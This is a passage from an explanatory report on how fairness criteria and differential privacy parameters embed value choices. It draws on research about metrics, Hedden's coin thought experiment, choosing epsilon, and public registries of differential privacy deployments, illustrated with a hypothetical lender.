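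Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, review earlier research and find a similar contrast between types of noise. Central noise can widen gaps between groups, and some theoretical results show that it conflicts with fairness in any usefully accurate model. Local noise on group membership tends to narrow the gaps. They design a form of local noise to reduce disparities, and report that it does so while keeping accuracy close to that of models trained without privacy.

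One of their signs of unfairness in the data, the gap in base rates between the reported groups, needs careful interpretation because local noise shrinks it automatically. At ε = 1, the lender's base rates of 60% and 30% would appear only 14 points apart, although nobody's ability to repay had changed. Applicants can benefit only if the unreliable labels make the model rely less on group membership. Their experiments suggest that this happens, but it would not help a lender whose model already ignores group membership.

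The evidence for language models comes from a single system, VaultGemma, a small model trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 for each training example. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared it with two similar models trained without differential privacy. One test measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite, with 50% being neutral. On sentences about gender and occupations, VaultGemma scored 50%, and the other two scored 59% and 62%. The difference did not appear consistently in text the models wrote. The three models also differ in design or size, so differential privacy may not be the only cause.

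Tenorio and colleagues then asked the models to predict people's incomes from the Adult data. Without worked examples, the two ordinary models had no measurable disparity between Black and white people, but they were right exactly 50% of the time on a test set in which half of the people had high incomes. A model that gives everybody the same answer would get the same result. Heavy noise can make a model similarly uninformative, so a lender that requires strict fairness and very strong privacy but sets no minimum for performance could end up with a model that meets both limits and is useless for predicting who will repay.

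## Which value choices does translation hide, and how can they be shown?

Whoever sets a limit of five percentage points on the gap between two groups is deciding how much inequality to tolerate. Several researchers argue that a formula can make such a moral decision look technical. The people it affects may then never find out that anyone had a choice.

### From an idea to a formula

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach borrow the social sciences' distinction between a "construct", which nobody can observe directly, and its measurement. They treat fairness as a construct and a metric such as demographic parity as an attempt to measure it, which may fail. They also call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. Two engineers who argue about equalized odds and predictive parity may therefore have a moral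 disagreement that data cannot resolve. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to test fairness metrics as psychologists test questionnaires, for example by checking whether a metric covers the whole concept and what happens once people act on it.

Agreeing on a concept does not settle the formula either. Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, asked 480 people to rate the fairness of invented scholarship awards, in which eight students received between $8,000 and $1,000 according to their rank. The researchers compared two metrics for the same idea, a version of demographic parity for rankings. NDKL looks at each group's share of the top place, the top two places, the top three and so on, and gives most weight to the highest places. ARP counts how often a student from one group ranks above a student from the other. With four students in each group, the two can disagree:

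| Ranking, from first to last | Best possible NDKL | Best possible ARP | Money for A | Money for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | yes | no | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| B B A A A A B B | no | yes | $18,000 | $18,000 |

Alkhathlan and colleagues found some preference for NDKL, but that preference may have little to do with the metric itself. Participants strongly favoured rankings close to the order of the students' grades, and when the groups were equal in size, the rankings that did well only on NDKL were closer to that order than those that did well only on ARP.

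Selbst, boyd and colleagues describe a broader problem, the "formalism trap", in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). People fall into it when they treat a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and people's ability to contest a decision. Suppose two lenders have identical approval and error rates, but only one tells rejected applicants why and corrects mistakes in their records. Criteria based on those rates cannot distinguish between the lenders.

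Some value choices are made when a team decides what to predict, before anyone mentions fairness. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. In one project, the team tried to identify "high-quality" leads among people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. It ended up predicting credit scores, largely because of the data it could get. Finding people whom dealers would finance is a different goal from finding people with better credit scores, and it has different consequences for those left out. A fairness test on the finished model would not reveal that the team had replaced the first goal with the second.

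Assumptions about the data matter as well. The two worldviews that the Fairness Compass uses, "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal", come from *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016) by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian. They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about, such as a borrower's reliability, from the records meant to reflect it. Nobody can observe reliability itself, so a lender cannot tell from the records alone whether they reflect it equally well for both groups, and has to make an assumption. Friedler and colleagues show that a method that is fair under one worldview can be unfair under the other.

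### The choices behind the lender's settings

Suppose the lender has translated the regulator's request into demographic parity with a limit of five points, and publishes its annual figures with ε = 1. The choices behind those settings might have come about like this:

| Choice | Who made it | Another defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict repayment | Managers, when they ordered the model | Predict whether borrowers can afford the loan |
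| Trust the recorded outcomes | Nobody, because the question never came up | Treat part of the gap in base rates as a result of past injustice |
| Compare groups A and B | The legal department | Check subgroups too, such as older women |
| Use demographic parity | An engineer | Compare applicants with similar incomes |
| Measure the gap as a difference | The software's developers | Use a ratio |
| Allow five points | An engineer, who read "not differ much" as "moderate" | Two points, or ten |
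| Close the gap by approving more of group B | The managers, who wanted to keep lending | Approve fewer of group A |
| Protect a customer's whole history | An engineer | Protect single payments |
| Set ε to 1 | A statistician, who copied another company | Derive ε from a limit on risk |
| Renew the privacy budget every year | Nobody, because it was the default | Use one budget for all years |

The regulator made none of these choices, although the result carries its authority. Sanchez and colleagues' policy tuple would record some of them, but not what the model predicts, whether the outcomes can be trusted, how long the privacy budget lasts or who made each choice.

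The lender can find out which choices matter by changing one at a time. The yearly renewal of the privacy budget, which nobody consciously chose, matters a great deal because it raises the total ε from 1 to 10 over a decade.

### Does any statistical criterion capture fairness?

If one fairness criterion were the right one, choosing a formula would be a question of correctness rather than values. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) considers whether a predictive system must satisfy each of eleven criteria to be fair, and he doubts that most of them are necessary.

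The argument uses a thought experiment. Everybody receives a coin marked with its true probability of landing heads, and then goes into one of two rooms. A predictor reads the number on each coin and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the room, and no other method could do better. Now suppose that each room holds 20 people:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 75%, 8 marked 12.5% | 10 marked 60%, 10 marked 40% |
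| Expected share of heads (base rate) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads (false positive rate) | 30% | 40% |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails (false negative rate) | 10% | 40% |
| Predicted heads that land heads (positive predictive value) | 75% | 60% |

The predictor violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, yet it does not seem unfair to anyone. The proofs that fairness criteria conflict assume that base rates differ between groups, but here they are equal. The predictor satisfies only one of the eleven criteria, calibration within groups, because coins marked 75% land heads 75% of the time in either room. Hedden concludes that violating the other ten does not in itself make a predictor unfair, although it may still be evidence of unfairness.

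Hedden's argument is mainly about predictions and only secondarily about the decisions people base on them. A lender that predicts repayment fairly can still use the predictions unfairly, for instance by charging the riskiest applicants exploitative rates.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The number on a coin is a fact about that coin, whereas a credit score is an estimate based on how similar people behaved. Hertweck and colleagues consider this difference morally important, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people.

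The coins in room B are hard to predict because they are close to even. If scores for applicants in group B are also close to even, this may be because the lender collects mortgage records, which few of them have, and ignores their rent payments. Reliable applicants are then harmed by the lender's choice of data, which the lender could change. This possibility is a good reason to investigate unequal error rates. But Hedden already accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, so the remaining disagreement is about whether they are unfair in themselves.

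In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates. She argues that predictive parity concerns what we should believe about people, while error rates are more relevant to how we should treat them. Any decision-maker who sets a threshold accepts more errors of one kind to get fewer of the other. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, the decision-maker may be giving less weight to one group's interests. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants, but only about half the false negative rate for white defendants. The system therefore erred towards severity for black defendants and leniency for white defendants.

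Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof. This caution is needed because the ratio in the coin example is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though the predictor applies the same threshold to everyone. An auditor who finds unequal ratios should check whether the thresholds differ and whether the data are less informative for one group.

Calibration also has critics. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration is unfair bias, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on the case.

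Calibration is also not enough to make decisions fair. In the lending example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. A lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender would approve all of group A and reject all of group B, including the 300 people who would repay. If the groups live in different neighbourhoods, the lender could get the same result by using postcodes instead of group membership. In an abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the computer scientist Sharad Goel warns that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable". Goel adds that requiring equal error rates, or banning the use of protected attributes, can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect.

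Other researchers look for criteria that conflict less. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called Spanning. Every calibrated system satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. This weakens the claim that every attractive set of criteria must conflict, but a lender would still need a reason to consider a system fair because it satisfies both Spanning and equalized odds.

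In practice, a criterion is most defensible when used as an alarm, as the four-fifths rule originally was. But someone must first decide which differences matter. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* treats this as a separate moral question, asking why we should object to differences between groups and which groups should concern us.

### Epsilon as a social choice

Privacy has a more widely accepted formal definition than fairness, but setting its numerical limit, epsilon, still involves a value judgement. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2019), by Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, and Schmutte, treats this as a problem of dividing a scarce resource. Everyone who uses a published table gets the same accuracy, and everyone in the data gets the same guarantee, so individuals cannot choose their own epsilon.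 In this analysis, an agency should increase epsilon until the total benefit of slightly more accuracy, across everyone who gains from it, equals the total harm from the resulting loss of privacy, across everyone who bears it.

The lender could apply a simplified version of this reasoning to a single count. Suppose that each of N applicants would pay c dollars to avoid one unit of ε, and that each person by which the count is wrong costs its users K dollars. The average error of Laplace noise is 1/ε, so the total cost is

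N × c × ε + K / ε

which is lowest when

ε = √(K / (N × c))

With 2,000 applicants, c = $1 and K = $500, the best ε is 0.5. If applicants care four times as much about privacy, it falls to 0.25.

The formula depends only on the total that applicants would pay. If 1,900 applicants do not care and the other 100 would each pay $20, ε is still 0.5, although those 100 people may have a great deal to lose. Poorer applicants may also offer less simply because they have less money. The calculation moves the value judgement from ε to the prices. The lender can discuss prices with its customers more easily than ε, but it still has to find out what those prices are. Abowd and Schmutte acknowledge that progress depends on better estimates of what people would pay for privacy and accuracy.

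Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) also call the level of protection a "significant social choice" in *Differential Privacy in Practice*. In their view, weaker protection may be acceptable in the search for a cancer cure, or where contracts and laws also restrict what people do with the data. So the same epsilon could be reasonable for a hospital but too high for a lender.

Making a number public does not guarantee a useful debate about it. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2022) studies the dispute over the 2020 census, partly through fieldwork. Many users had treated published census figures as simple counts, although the figures already contained mistakes, estimates for households that had not answered, and the effects of swapping. Computer scientists saw the figures as uncertain from the start, so they asked how to add uncertainty in a controlled way. Users who believed they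 had been working with facts thought the Bureau was corrupting good data.

boyd and Sarathy conclude that the two sides were really fighting about trust and the legitimacy of the census. Better explanations of epsilon could not settle that, because the new method had exposed limitations in the data that users had been able to ignore. In their view, restoring trust requires a new shared understanding of what census statistics are. This suggests that an organisation should discuss the errors already in its data before it asks people how much noise to add.

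### The case for explicit numbers

People who rely on vague words and human judgement still make all of these choices. A loan officer who promises to treat everyone fairly also weighs the risk of bad loans against the risk of rejecting people who would have repaid, but leaves no record of how much weight each gets and may not know. An auditor can run a model twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's group, but can't repeat this test with the officer, who can't forget the first application before reading the second.

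Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein develop this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They say that the ambiguity of human decisions often makes discrimination very hard to prove. Developers of an algorithm must specify an objective and choose data, and investigators can examine these choices later. They can do so only if the law requires organisations to keep the relevant records and give investigators access.

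Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan make a similar case for epsilon. An organisation that uses differential privacy has to choose a balance between privacy and accuracy, and outsiders can then compare its choice with other organisations' choices. A regulator can also set epsilon instead of leaving it to the organisation.

The census supports this argument, since users could dispute epsilon but not the secret details of swapping. The Commerce Department's later ban on noise did not remove the trade-off. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers, Dwork (2026) predicts that the ban will lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Without a number like epsilon, it will be harder to tell which has happened.

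But a published number reveals only the choice it records. The lender and its regulator could spend months arguing over whether the limit should be four or five points without ever asking whether the model should predict repayment. The defenders are therefore right about the choices that people can inspect, but the critics' point still holds for unrecorded ones.

### A public registry of epsilons

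Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed people who had put differential privacy into practice and found that they had no consensus on how to choose epsilon and shared little of their experience. They proposed an "Epsilon Registry" in which organisations would publish their epsilons and related decisions. They hoped organisations would learn from one another and that public comparison would push them to protect people better.

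The example of a survey about flossing shows why the decisions related to epsilon are essential. A system that publishes everybody's name and flossing habits has an infinite epsilon, but so does one that publishes only the exact number of people who floss.

OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, launched such a registry in September 2025, building on a prototype by the privacy company Oblivious. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, developed much of its design. Each entry belongs to one of three tiers:

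| Tier | What the entry adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Who publishes the data, and for what purpose |
| 2 | Epsilon and similar parameters, the privacy unit, and where the noise is added |
| 3 | Figures published without noise, how the budget renews, whom people have to trust, and the reasons for these choices |

The reasons reveal the most about value choices, but organisations can leave them out by staying in a lower tier. In the researchers' prototype, 11 of the 21 entries were below Tier 3, even though they had chosen the cases partly for how much detail was available.

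Nanayakkara and colleagues watched 16 practitioners use the prototype for about an hour each. When planning a new system, most looked for similar ones as a reference, but they disagreed about what made systems similar. Some compared the type of output, and others compared the subject or size of the data. One wanted to choose parameters that would rank among the best 5% or 10%, provided the results were accurate enough. Another wanted to know what risk had worried the people who made the original choice.

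Two participants warned that a registry could make popular choices standard even if they were poor. One imagined the justification as "Well, because everyone else was doing it." The history of the four-fifths rule shows that this concern is realistic. A median of published epsilons would show what organisations are used to, not how much risk their customers accept. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest adding a discussion board so that people can argue about a choice before it becomes a norm.

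The study also found a conflict within the original proposal. Dwork and colleagues wanted comparisons to put pressure on organisations, but several participants feared criticism or trouble with regulators. One pointed out that an entry can reveal that a company holds sensitive data. Another thought the registry should discourage rankings, because organisations with weak guarantees would otherwise stay away. As long as entries are voluntary, the registry will probably attract organisations that are proud of their settings, while those with the most to explain can stay out. Organisations do have some reason to disclose more, because participants tended to trust systems more when they had more detail, even though the researchers had told them that tiers did not measure quality.

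The study's participants were mostly experts whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts, and 14 of the 16 had doctorates. The study does not show whether the people in the data could use such a registry.

### NIST's plans

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed hosting the registry. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft, proposes that a steering committee set policy and an editorial board review entries, while NIST keeps final control. The committee and the board would seek members from universities, professional organisations, industry, data protection law and regulators. The draft does not reserve a place for the people whose data these systems use, so they would have no direct say over which choices an entry must disclose.

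Entries would be statements by organisations or summaries of published documents. Editors would check whether an entry is complete and plausible but would not inspect the code, so a company could publish a sensible epsilon and still make a mistake in its software. The draft also needs some repair because it allows an editorial board of three members but requires at least six to be present for a decision.

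The planned launch of the registry at NIST is behind schedule. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), a February presentation, gave a target of about August. In April, Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* reported that NIST had not yet made a final decision. NIST's page for the draft lists no later version, and NIST does not appear to have launched the registry by early December. OpenDP's version remains online.

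NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but the department's ban on noise does not stop NIST from hosting the registry. Neither has said publicly whether the ban has affected the plans.

### Could fairness have a registry?

Fairness has partial equivalents of OpenDP's entries. Model cards, which inspired the format of those entries, describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. New York City makes some employers publish selection-rate ratios, and the Fairness Compass lets users record a reason at every branch. None of these is a shared collection where a lender could look up which criterion others chose for a similar decision, which alternatives they rejected, and why.

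Such a collection would be harder to build than a registry of epsilons. Two privacy guarantees with the same definition, privacy unit and epsilon are directly comparable, but a five-point gap in approval rates measures something different from a five-point gap in error rates. An organisation also sets its epsilon in advance, whereas its disparity changes with every new group of applicants.

Legal risk is probably the larger obstacle, at least in the United States. An employer that publishes a large gap gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. If it instead publishes that it chose a model to narrow a racial gap, the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion suggests that the government might treat that choice as intentional discrimination. Few companies would volunteer either piece of information. It would be more realistic to start with public agencies, which already have to account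 for many of their decisions.

A useful entry would include results under the criteria that the organisation did not choose. Suppose the lender meets its five-point limit by approving 510 people in group B. Even if it finds all 60 repayers whom it had previously missed, its entry would have to show this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved (the chosen criterion) | 56% | 51% |
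| Repayers approved | 80% | at most 100% |
| Defaulters approved | 20% | at least 30% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 86% | at most 59% |

The entry should also explain why the lender accepted these differences, who made the decision and whom they consulted. A rejected applicant in group A could then see that applicants who would repay may be more likely to get a loan if they are in group B, and could challenge the criterion as well as the rejection.
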